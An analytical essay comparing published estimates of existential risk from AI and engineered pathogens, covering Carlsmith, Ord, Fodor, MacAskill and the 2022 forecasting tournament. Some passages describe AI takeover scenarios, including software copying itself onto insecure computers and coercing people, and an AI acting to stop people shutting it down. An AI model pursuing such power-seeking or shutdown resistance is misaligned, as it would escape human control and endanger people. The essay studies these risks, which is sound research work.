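The best-known calculated estimate for AI, which is not based on records of past events, comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
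| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that sometimes do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, with a high impact such as a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
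| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he revised it to more than 10%.

No premise in Carlsmith's chain specifies a death toll, and people could survive the outcome in the last one. This also makes his estimates for the earlier stages easy to misread. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's forecasts on AI, lists Carlsmith's 14% next to forecasts of the probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity, but the 14% covers the chain only through its fourth premise, which a trillion dollars of damage would satisfy even if nobody died.

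A reader can replace any of Carlsmith's numbers and recalculate the result. Anyone who now treats the first two premises as certain, for instance, gets 9.9% by multiplying the other four. But the framework does little to produce agreement. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, reviewers who applied it to the same question reached answers about six orders of magnitude apart, which is an average factor of ten for each of the six premises.

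Long chains can also bias the answer. Someone who finds each of six premises fairly likely and gives each one 65% ends up at 7.5%, perhaps without ever having believed the outcome was that unlikely. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, and this one leaves out people deliberately using AI to cause one. These problems can make the estimate too low, but six plausible steps in a row can also make a story more convincing than it should be, much as spelling out the hazards may have raised the answers in Oxford.

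### Records and judgements

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate from past events, so someone who doubts their exponent for wars can fit a different curve to the same wars, as Grilo did. Carlsmith multiplies judgements about something that has never happened. There are no past attempts by AI systems to take power from humanity to compare with his 40% for the fifth premise, so someone who doubts that figure can only offer a different judgement.

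Estimates of extinction risk from pathogens also depend partly on judgement, as those for AI do. Past attacks, wars and accidents can help narrow the estimate for a bad pandemic or a large war, but none came close to causing extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore assume a probability that such a disaster would lead to extinction, using 1 in 10,000 in one model and 10% in the other.

Carlsmith's 5% is a judgement about the future, while the 0.019% from the power laws is extrapolated from historical data, so dividing one by the other does not show that AI is about 260 times as dangerous as biological weapons. The Oxford respondents, who gave opinions about both, put the ratio for extinction at 2.5. Most of the difference between 2.5 and 260 comes from comparing estimates made by different methods.

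Extrapolating from past deaths is possible for AI too. Someone could collect deaths from machines, such as factory and traffic accidents, and extend the curve to an event that kills everyone, which would give a tiny probability. Anyone worried about AI would reject that estimate, because they fear a kind of machine that isn't in the data. People worried about engineered pathogens have the same objection to a curve drawn through anthrax letters and plague attacks from the 1940s. Their objection is somewhat weaker, because an engineered pathogen would still have to spread from person to person as earlier diseases did.

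## Per-century estimates in books

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord bases his estimate mainly on the future technology that Millett and Snyder-Beattie left out. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, about 175 times their power-law figure for extinction. He puts the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10, three times as high as for engineered pandemics.

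| Hazard | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
| --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
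| All risks | 1 in 6 |

Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars add almost nothing to the total risk. If the hazards are independent, their combined risk is about 18%, which is close to 1 in 6 given how rounded the figures are. Ord gives unforeseen dangers the same 1 in 30 as engineered pandemics. Nobody can have direct evidence about an unforeseen danger, so even a figure that large in his table can rest on little evidence.

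Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed Ord for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in the week his book came out in Britain. The interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, introduced his figures as chances of human extinction. Ord meant existential catastrophe, which he dates to the moment when humanity can no longer prevent the loss of its potential, even if the deaths come later. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, a minister also gave Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds of human extinction.

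In estimating 1 in 6, Ord also assumes that people will respond to the danger. If the world kept mostly ignoring these risks, he would guess about 1 in 3. He expects near misses with AI and engineered pathogens to frighten governments into action, so someone who shares his view of the technology but has less faith in governments should give higher figures.

### Laboratories, weapons programmes and small groups

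Ord's low figure for natural pandemics is based largely on humanity having survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so the true risk must have been far lower. Crowding and air travel may have raised it since, while medicine has lowered it, and Ord guesses that these changes roughly cancel out. The argument doesn't apply to engineered pathogens, which are too new to have a record.

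Ord offers three kinds of evidence for those, one of which is the history of laboratory escapes. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a badly maintained pipe at a British high-security laboratory. The laboratory repaired the pipe and got its licence back, but the virus leaked again two weeks later. Ord concludes that even the highest level of containment is inadequate for pathogens that could cause a pandemic at least as bad as the 1918 influenza.

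Ord also considers the risk from states. The Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories, reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons each of smallpox and plague, and had accidents that killed people. Ord has no evidence that any state has tried to make a pathogen that would threaten all of humanity, but he thinks the logic of deterrence could lead a state to try. The Biological Weapons Convention gives limited protection because it has four staff and no strong means of verification. The Soviet Union violated it for years.

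Finally, he argues that biotechnology is spreading. The cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of 10,000 after 2007, and students can soon use techniques that once required a leading scientist. Very few people want to kill everyone, but as more people gain the means, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that little of the risk comes from gain-of-function research, because even a modified virus resembles its natural relatives and would be unlikely to kill everyone. He thinks armies have the resources to do worse but rarely want to. Cults might want to, and although they lack the resources, he expects access to spread, so he guesses that small groups account for more of the century's risk than states do. The best-documented parts of his case, the laboratory accidents and the Soviet programme, therefore concern the dangers that he thinks contribute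 less.

He also doesn't show how the parts combine. In the interview he gave a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which multiply to 1 in 1,000. He gave no such split for engineered pandemics. A reader could get 1 in 30 from a 1 in 3 chance that somebody releases a pathogen meant to kill everyone and a 1 in 10 chance that it succeeds. If those chances were instead 1 in 30 and 1 in 100, the result would be 1 in 3,000. The evidence about leaks and stockpiles helps little in choosing between these pairs.

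Part of the explanation is that Ord held material back. When asked whether he had bitten his tongue while writing about the worst possibilities, he answered, "Quite a lot." This was reasonable, since publishing a list of them could help an attacker, but readers can't judge how strong the missing material is. Ord accepted this and said people shouldn't simply trust anyone who claims to have heard frightening things.

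### Two steps to 1 in 10

Ord's AI figure is easier to take apart. He gives a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future:

50% × 20% = 10%

Ord bases the 50% partly on his own knowledge of the field and partly on surveys of AI researchers and the public, which he says give about the same answer. The survey answers depend on the wording. As he notes in the book, researchers gave even odds that AI would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2061, but those asked about every occupation gave 2138. His hundred years end around 2120, so the second wording would put the probability below 50%. Progress since 2020 has made the arrival of such AI much easier to believe. Anyone who now thinks it is almost certain, and keeps Ord's 20%, gets a risk of about 1 in 5.

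The 20% estimate rests on a comparison with orangutans and on the outlook of researchers trying to make AI systems share human values. Humans rather than orangutans control the planet's future because humans are more intelligent and better at cooperating and passing on knowledge, so building something that surpasses people in these respects puts that control in doubt. The researchers find their problem very hard and aren't especially hopeful, but they chose the work because they thought the problem was serious, so their pessimism is weaker evidence than it looks.

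Ord also argues that software could take power without robots by copying itself onto millions of poorly secured computers and paying, threatening or persuading people to act for it. He points out that Hitler and Stalin, each a single person, came to control a large part of the world's military power by working through others.

### What the 3-to-1 ratio covers

In the caption to his table, Ord asks readers to treat the figures as showing only the right order of magnitude. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* attributed Ord's factor-of-3 margin of error to rounding, because a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by at most √10, or about 3.2. That explanation works for 1 in 10 but not for 1 in 30, which is about halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic scale and so doesn't identify an order of magnitude.

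Taken literally, Ord's factor of 3 gives ranges of 1.1–10% for engineered pandemics and 3.3–30% for AI. These ranges overlap, so engineered pandemics could be the greater danger within his margin of error. That margin may be too narrow, because he told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI estimate of 2% would not be very different from his 10%, and that a little evidence could move such an uncertain number by a factor of five.

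The ratio also applies only to existential catastrophe. Ord said he wasn't claiming that AI is an extinction risk, since a system that had gone badly wrong might keep people alive because they were the most interesting thing within its reach. Extinction probably makes up more of the pandemic total, because Ord counts a collapse only if no civilisation remains anywhere and people are more likely to die out than to rebuild. He thinks rebuilding is likely, since civilisation arose independently more than five times. Suppose all of his 1 in 30 is extinction. AI would then be the greater extinction risk only if more than a third of the AI catastrophes he envisages killed everyone, and he gives no figure for that. Ord therefore didn't claim that AI is three times as likely as a pathogen to wipe out humanity, and readers who quote his table to show this are misreading it.

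### Thorstad's case against 1 in 30

Thorstad examines whether each piece of evidence in Ord's chapter on pandemics supports a figure as high as 1 in 30. The laboratory escapes don't, because they show a risk of pandemics on the scale of 1918, and nobody thinks such a pandemic has a 1 in 30 chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

Thorstad accuses Ord of reporting the alarming facts about the Soviet programme and leaving out its disappointing results. Thorstad quotes a biological weapons expert who concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. The complaint is fair, though a weapon can fail on the battlefield because it is hard to control, which wouldn't trouble someone who wanted to kill everybody. The programme's record does show that thousands of scientists and a state budget don't guarantee success, and Ord expects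 most of the danger to come from groups with far fewer resources.

Thorstad also thinks deterrence needs more than one sentence of discussion, since states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim. James Fodor, whose review of the book contains the much lower estimates mentioned earlier, adds that a deterrent works only if enemies believe it exists, and that a state could prove it had an extinction-level pathogen only by revealing enough for others to prepare defences.

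Ord's case depends mostly on the argument about wider access. Against it, Thorstad cites a study in which Catherine Jefferson and colleagues concluded that a bioterrorist attack would probably be crude and kill far fewer people than the usual mass-casualty scenarios assume. Ord answers by asking what will happen when the people able to start a global pandemic include a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad replies that questions are not arguments, and that Ord never shows in the chapter that access will widen that far.

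The best reply is that we can infer little about 2085 from today's amateur biology. Another commenter accepted this only in part, because researchers could, for example, check whether laboratory accidents rose as sequencing got cheaper and project the trend forward. Vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so later technology could raise or lower the risk. The commenter still expected it to rise, but found Ord's figure ad hoc and opaque.

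Thorstad suspects that even the 1 in 10,000 estimate for natural pandemics is too high, because he doubts that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include one existential catastrophe. A reader objected that the comparison should be with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some much deadlier than Covid. That seems right, but it leaves open how many would be deadly enough.

The underlying disagreement is about what probability to start from. Most conceivable events have a negligible chance of ending humanity's future, perhaps one in ten billion or less, so Thorstad wants a detailed argument before accepting anything as high as 1 in 30. Ord rejects a deliberately sceptical starting point. He told his interviewers that people should start with whatever seems realistic and adjust for the evidence, and that they will reach different numbers where evidence is scarce. He was talking about AI, where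 he could at least start from surveys of researchers. He has no equivalent for engineered pandemics, so it is harder to tell his starting point from his conclusion.

Ord and Thorstad disagree less about the chapter than they seem to. Ord said he didn't expect it to compel anyone to accept his numbers. He published them because he thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk serious without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. Thorstad is right that the published evidence doesn't support a figure as high as 1 in 30. That is a reason not to cite the book as having established the figure, but it doesn't make any particular lower figure correct.

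The highest estimates in Ord's table also call for caution for a statistical reason. When someone ranks very uncertain estimates, the highest ones are more likely than the rest to be too high. Ord agreed with Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, that his highest figures tend to go to the least precedented dangers. He thinks this is correct, because it takes a long record to show that a risk is low. But the same pattern would appear if his largest errors were where he had the least data.

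### Fodor's recalculation

Fodor tried to do what Ord had not, and broke each risk into steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Engineered pandemic** | | |
| A pathogen able to cause extinction is biologically possible | 1% | 1% |
| Creating it becomes feasible within a century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Someone produces and releases it | 20% | 0.02% |
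| Public-health measures fail in all major countries | 10% | 0.002% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% | 0.0002% |
| **Unaligned AI** | | |
| AI outperforms people at essentially everything within a century | 50% | 50% |
| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 0.5% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 0.05% |

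Ord's figures are about 17,000 times higher for pandemics and 200 times higher for AI.

Fodor's main argument about pathogens is that killing everyone is far harder than killing nearly everyone. A disease that killed 90% of people would leave about 800 million alive. A pandemic and its after-effects would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to bring the population below 7,000, roughly the level at which Fodor thinks it might not recover. Civilisation survived the Black Death, which killed up to half the people in parts of Europe, and the loss of up to 90% of Mesoamerica's population in the sixteenth century. Fodor also thinks Ord leaves out that wider access to biotechnology helps people who want to prevent disease, and that these people are much more numerous and better funded than those who want to cause it.

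Fodor argues that an AI would need more than intelligence to gain power. Hitler and Stalin took over existing institutions through oratory, scheming and the loyalty of followers, and neither was the most intelligent person of his generation. One commenter answered that an AI system could learn those skills too, and could use them through a screen. Fodor also doubted in 2020 that existing methods would lead to human-level AI, an argument that later progress has badly weakened. Dropping this argument changes the estimate little, since raising the first step from 50% to 100% only doubles the result, to 0.1%, and the three 10% figures that follow still keep it low.

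Fodor converted verbal judgments into those figures, assigning 10% to most of the steps, which were judged "unlikely", and 1% to the first pathogen step, which was judged "very unlikely". Assigning 51% to each of the five pandemic steps would give Ord's 1 in 30, and assigning 56% to each of the four AI steps would give 1 in 10. The 17,000-fold gap therefore results from one person judging each step unlikely and another judging each about as likely as not. If Fodor had given even odds that an extinction-level pathogen is possible and changed nothing else, the answer would have been 0.01%, the same as the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100.

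The choice of steps affects the result as much as the probabilities assigned to them. A commenter who put different probabilities into Fodor's four AI steps got about 1%. The commenter then merged the two middle steps, to allow for many AI systems seizing power together instead of a single dominant one, and got 8%. The pandemic chain has a similar weakness in its last two steps. A pathogen that had already defeated public-health measures in all major countries would be exceptionally hard to stop, and the disruption would by then be slowing laboratories and vaccine factories, so 10% for the failure of medicine looks low.

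The gap between Fodor's and Ord's pandemic estimates can't be explained much by differences in what they estimated, though some readers object that Fodor's chain ends in extinction while Ord also counts a permanent collapse. A permanent collapse would have to be thousands of times more likely than extinction to explain the gap, and Ord expects civilisation to recover from most collapses. The objection doesn't apply to the AI estimates, since Fodor's last step for AI includes permanent control over living people.

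Fodor asks readers not to take the results very seriously, and defends the exercise because it lets others see where they disagree. It does that well, but its evidence is no better than Ord's, and a number calculated from five guesses can look more reliable than a single guess while being just as uncertain.

### Ord's 2024 update

Ord reassessed both risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk. He gave no new figures, because the old ones were heavily rounded and he thought none had moved far. He called the picture mixed for both pandemics and AI, with no clear direction overall. If estimates are rounded to 1 in 10, 1 in 30 or 1 in 100, a risk can rise by half, from 1 in 30 to 1 in 20, without its published figure changing.

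Much of the new evidence on pandemics came from Covid-19. Several vaccines were ready within a year, although the expert consensus had been that one would take at least a couple of years. But health agencies performed worse than Ord had expected, people soon split along political lines, and Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He was enthusiastic about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample to spot new diseases early and about cleaning indoor air, both of which would work against unfamiliar pathogens. He was already worried about the spread of expertise, and he thought language models would speed it up and so increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities.

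He also described gain-of-function research as one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most while he wrote the book. In 2020 he had told Wiblin and colleagues that not much of the risk came from it. The two statements are compatible if by extreme pandemics he meant ones that kill many millions without threatening humanity's future. His evidence on laboratory leaks also best supports a risk of that kind of pandemic.

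On AI, Ord noted that the leading systems when he was writing the book were agents trained to win games, with no information about human values. Language models had since replaced them, and these are trained on an enormous amount of text about human values, so the problem had become getting the systems to be guided by those values. Language models also weren't inherently agents, so the book's central scenario, in which an AI agent seizes control, didn't directly apply to them. He still expected people to build powerful agents out of them. He thought competition between the largest technology companies had made the situation worse and government interest had improved it. Ord didn't say how much weight he gave each change, so readers can't tell how nearly the good and bad changes offset each other.

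### Rees and MacAskill

The astronomer Martin Rees gave a much higher figure in *Our Final Century* (2003), which later papers often misquote as a 50% chance of human extinction by 2100. According to the entry in Aird's database, Rees thought "our present civilisation" had no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Present civilisation could end while billions of people lived on, and their descendants could rebuild. Ord's standard for collapse, no civilisation anywhere and little prospect of its return, is far stricter. Rees separately bet on a biological disaster, but his 50% covers all hazards together, so it can't be used to compare the risks from AI and pathogens.

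The philosopher William MacAskill, who has worked closely with Ord, was more reluctant to publish numbers. In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3%, and says most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. The forecaster Eli Lifland complains in *My take on What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill's views on AI and biological risk are buried in that endnote, and that the main text's estimates of biological risk are other people's. Readers of the main text therefore can't compare the two hazards as they can with Ord's table.

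Lifland infers from the same endnote that MacAskill sees about a 33% chance of AI capable of transforming the world by 2100. MacAskill's 3% chance of takeover then implies a risk of about 9% if such AI arrives, compared with Ord's 20%. MacAskill's overall figure is about a third of Ord's because he thinks the technology is both less likely to arrive and less dangerous if it does. Lifland thinks 3% is far too low, and gets 35% by assigning higher probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises and extending the deadline to 2100.

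MacAskill's earlier estimate in Aird's database was 1% for existential risk of all kinds this century, which would leave at most 1% for engineered pandemics. His later estimate for AI takeover alone is much higher, at 3%, but this may not be an upward revision because the two figures may not describe the same event. MacAskill doesn't regard every takeover as the end of civilisation, because the AI systems might carry on a civilisation of their own, whose value he considers an open question. He also prefers to avoid the phrase "existential risk". Ord thinks that if humanity avoids catastrophe over the next few centuries, it has about an even chance of reaching something close to the best possible future. MacAskill thinks the odds are much lower, so he considers improving the future as important as surviving.

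In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill argues that the human species survives in most cases where AI takes power from humanity. He adds that if a pandemic did kill everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. He therefore gives a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. That figure is consistent with Ord's 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, because an AI takeover or human extinction would count towards Ord's figures but might not count towards MacAskill's.

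## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*The Precipice* helped prompt the XPT, which put questions like Ord's to a large group of people. In summer 2021 the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, applied for a grant to run it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that many people were citing Ord's table even though it held one person's forecasts, and that the earlier literature offered little else besides some think-tank reports and a survey that conference participants had filled in very quickly.

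The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. Their definition of an AI-caused catastrophe was three pages long, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from a bad effect to human extinction.

### Four stages and two kinds of forecaster

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risk in general. They first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with the expert teams mixing the fields, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other directly. Finally, each team read what other teams had concluded and could revise once more.

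Participants explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Everyone had to answer the main questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Karger now thinks fewer questions would have produced better discussion.

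About 500 people applied for the expert places, and research assistants screened them. The application, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, included questions about applicants' views on existential risk. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample who had more ties to effective altruism, and were probably younger on average, than most people would expect of experts.

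That probably raised the experts' figures, but the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend four months forecasting them, which would have lowered the figures. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real, so those who took part may be more worried than superforecasters in general.

Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the tournament's 2023 report with the later journal article, quotes the article's count of 111 people (72 superforecasters and 39 experts) who finished all four stages. That means 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left. Karger thinks this matters for measuring how people changed their minds but not much for the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. This argument is reasonable for AI, where about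 30 experts gave final forecasts, but much less reassuring for biology.

### Paying people to forecast 2100

For short-range questions, the organisers held back money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and used a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected reward for stating what they really believe. One common rule charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but writes *p* can expect a penalty of

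*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the answer, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to answer honestly.

But the incentive is very weak for rare events. Someone who believes 0.01% and writes 1% adds only about 0.0001 to their expected penalty, when the penalty for a confident wrong answer is 1. Past results don't help much in judging forecasts of rare events either. Karger points out that if people forecast a set of one-in-a-billion events, almost certainly none will happen, and nobody will learn whether the person who said one in a million was better than the person who said 1%.

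No rule of this kind works for human extinction by 2100, because nobody would be alive to be paid. The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. Each participant gave their own forecast, then predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and of the experts. If a participant expects the others to be well informed and to think carefully, working out the truth is a good way to predict their answers. How well this works depends on the group chosen. Karger notes that someone asked to predict what a random stranger thinks about a complicated subject might do best by answering 50%.

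Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring works. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned people to different incentives on questions that could later be checked. Karger describes three groups of about 500 members of the public. One received no reward for accuracy, another was rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and the last was rewarded for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded one. But those were short-range questions, on which superforecasters were already known to be good. If superforecasters share a mistaken view about extinction, reciprocal scoring rewards people for reproducing it.

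Hadshar lists this incentive as an advantage of the XPT over ordinary expert surveys. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament's report mainly uses participants' own forecasts. The advantage is therefore smaller than it sounds, since on the long-range questions participants were rewarded only for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

### Pathogen questions outside the debate

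The main tournament included questions on catastrophe and extinction from AI but not from pathogens. The organisers feared that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity, or everyone, might help somebody do it (an information hazard). They asked about these pathogen outcomes only in surveys before and after the main tournament, without written reasons. The main tournament did include a milder question, on whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

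According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but 73 superforecasters and 7 biorisk experts completed the second, which produced the published figures. Eight of the original 14 experts were graduate students, and one was a professor. Six worked on health security, one specialized in synthetic biology, and one specialized in bioengineering.

The biorisk experts' published figure for extinction is the median of seven answers, so it is one person's answer, the fourth highest. The figure could easily have been several times higher or lower if two of the seven had dropped out and two who did drop out had stayed.

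### The medians for 2100

In this table, the domain experts are the biorisk experts for pathogens and the AI experts for AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Gap in percentage points | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 6.25 | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen, catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
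| Engineered pathogen, extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Natural pathogen, catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Natural pathogen, extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.008 | 5.6 |
| AI, catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 |
| AI, extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |

The disagreement about extinction is widest for AI when measured in percentage points (2.62, against 0.99 for engineered pathogens), but widest for engineered pathogens when measured as a ratio (100, against about 8 for AI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, published in July 2023, emphasised the percentage-point gap for AI.

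Karger thinks the right measure depends on the use. The ratio between estimates matters when calculating expected deaths, because a probability a hundred times higher gives an answer a hundred times higher. The difference in percentage points matters more to someone who wants to keep the risk below some limit, such as 5%. The ratio is more relevant to most spending decisions, so the disagreement over pathogens is more important than the announcement suggests.

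The hundredfold gap comes mostly from one step. The experts thought an engineered pathogen was 2.6 times as likely to kill over 1% of humanity. Dividing each group's medians, the chance that such an event would grow into a catastrophe was 29% for the experts and 20% for the superforecasters, a factor of 1.5. The chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction was 1 in 3 for the experts and 1 in 80 for the superforecasters, a factor of 27:

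2.6 × 1.5 × 27 ≈ 100

On AI, by contrast, the two groups disagreed mainly about how likely a catastrophe was. The AI experts' estimate was 5.6 times the superforecasters', but the implied chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction was similar, at about 1 in 4 for the experts and 1 in 6 for the superforecasters. These figures are rough because each divides one median by another. The factor of 27 for engineered pandemics is too large for rounding to explain, but with only seven respondents it could be due to chance.

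The superforecasters and biorisk experts mainly disagreed about whether a pathogen that had killed 800 million people would go on to kill everyone else, and nobody recorded their reasons. The experts put the chance at 1 in 3, which is high compared with earlier estimates. The Oxford respondents' medians implied 1 in 5 after a billion deaths, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 1 in 10 after 5 billion. The experts' estimate would make more sense if they expected most catastrophes to come from somebody trying to kill everyone, but the survey had no question about this.

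Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 38 times that from engineered pathogens, while for domain experts the ratio was 3. The superforecasters' ratio compares two forecasts from the same group, but the experts' ratio compares AI experts' forecasts of AI risk with biorisk experts' forecasts of pathogen risk, so it would change if one field happened to attract more pessimistic people. For catastrophe, the ratios are much closer, at 2.7 for superforecasters and 4 for domain experts.

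Even the superforecasters' ratio of AI risk to engineered-pathogen risk rose from about 5 in the first survey, not far from Ord's 3, to 38 in the second. They first put extinction from AI at 0.5%. Their median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold between the surveys, while the biorisk experts' rose slightly. Williams found the same pattern among people who completed both surveys, so the dropouts didn't cause it. Months of arguing about milder outbreaks may have persuaded superforecasters that extinction was harder to cause than they had thought, or they may have become more comfortable writing very small numbers.

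Superforecasters put nuclear war's chance of causing a catastrophe at 4%, higher than AI's, but its chance of causing extinction at only 0.074%. That is still seven times their extinction figure for engineered pathogens, whereas Ord rates engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Williams writes that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear risk. This is hard to reconcile with the domain experts' median estimates for extinction, which were 1% among biorisk experts and 0.5% among nuclear experts, each for their own field.

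### Arguments about pathogens

The written arguments come from the main tournament, so they concern laboratory escapes, attacks with biological weapons, and pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity. Besides better medicine, one team cited the mixing of the world's populations through travel as a reason to expect fewer severe natural outbreaks than in the past. Many of the worst epidemics struck people with no previous exposure to the disease, as when smallpox reached the Americas. A known disease is now less likely to reach such a group, so mass deaths would require a new disease. Others thought that travel, denser settlement, climate change and ageing populations pushed the risk back up.

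The base rate was zero for most of the weapons questions. For state attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, however, forecasters usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons in China, and some also counted colonial uses of smallpox or the siege of Caffa in 1346. For laboratory escapes, they disagreed over whether to count suspected cases and near misses.

Most teams expected technology to give more people access to dangerous pathogens, and several forecasters thought creating these pathogens would be easier than defending against them. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen both lethal and contagious enough, and about whether an attacker who had one could use it successfully.

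Many forecasters saw little military value in biological weapons. They argued that armies can't aim them reliably, that they are expensive and difficult to develop, and that there are no good examples of them working. One forecaster couldn't see why a state would choose them when bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons are available. Other forecasters suggested that a state without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent, that some small group might want to kill everyone, and that later technology might let attackers protect their own side.

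The argument about military value is a good reason not to expect frequent large attacks by states. It doesn't apply to accidents, and it applies little to a group that wants indiscriminate death. It also can't explain the hundredfold gap, because it concerns whether an attack happens, and the two groups disagreed far more about what would follow a catastrophe.

### Arguments about AI

Hadshar groups the AI arguments by subject, and most of them concern timing, mechanism or motive. Karger cautions that research assistants condensed about a million words on AI, so the summaries reflect the assistants' judgement as well as the forecasters'.

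On timing, doubters argued that scaling laws, the observed patterns in how AI systems improve with more data and computing power, might fail. They also pointed to the poor record of predictions about advanced AI. Others answered that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected.

The arguments about how an AI system might kill everyone were closer to those about pathogens. Sceptics said that the logistics would be a huge problem, that an AI system would gain little by hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places, and that people would fight back. The other side listed many possible means, including nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, and biological weapons. They added that an AI system might improve itself until it had new ones, and that it would have to succeed only once.

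Superforecasters thought only 1 in 80 pathogen catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 1 in 6 AI catastrophes, perhaps because remoteness protects people better from a pathogen than from an AI. But biological weapons also appeared among the ways an AI could kill everyone, and anyone who thinks a pathogen could almost never do so should give little weight to the possibility that an AI would cause extinction this way.

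Sceptics said that AI systems would have no ill intent, or might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Others replied that a system wouldn't need ill will to cause harm. It might act first to stop people shutting it down, use up resources that people need, or make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing something else. Forecasters also disagreed about whether developers would work out how to give AI systems suitable goals, and whether people would hand over critical systems to AI because doing so was efficient.

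AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about timing than one might expect from these arguments. The median forecast for the arrival of an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined mainly as cheap AI able to replace human labour fully, had arrived by 2070.

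| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

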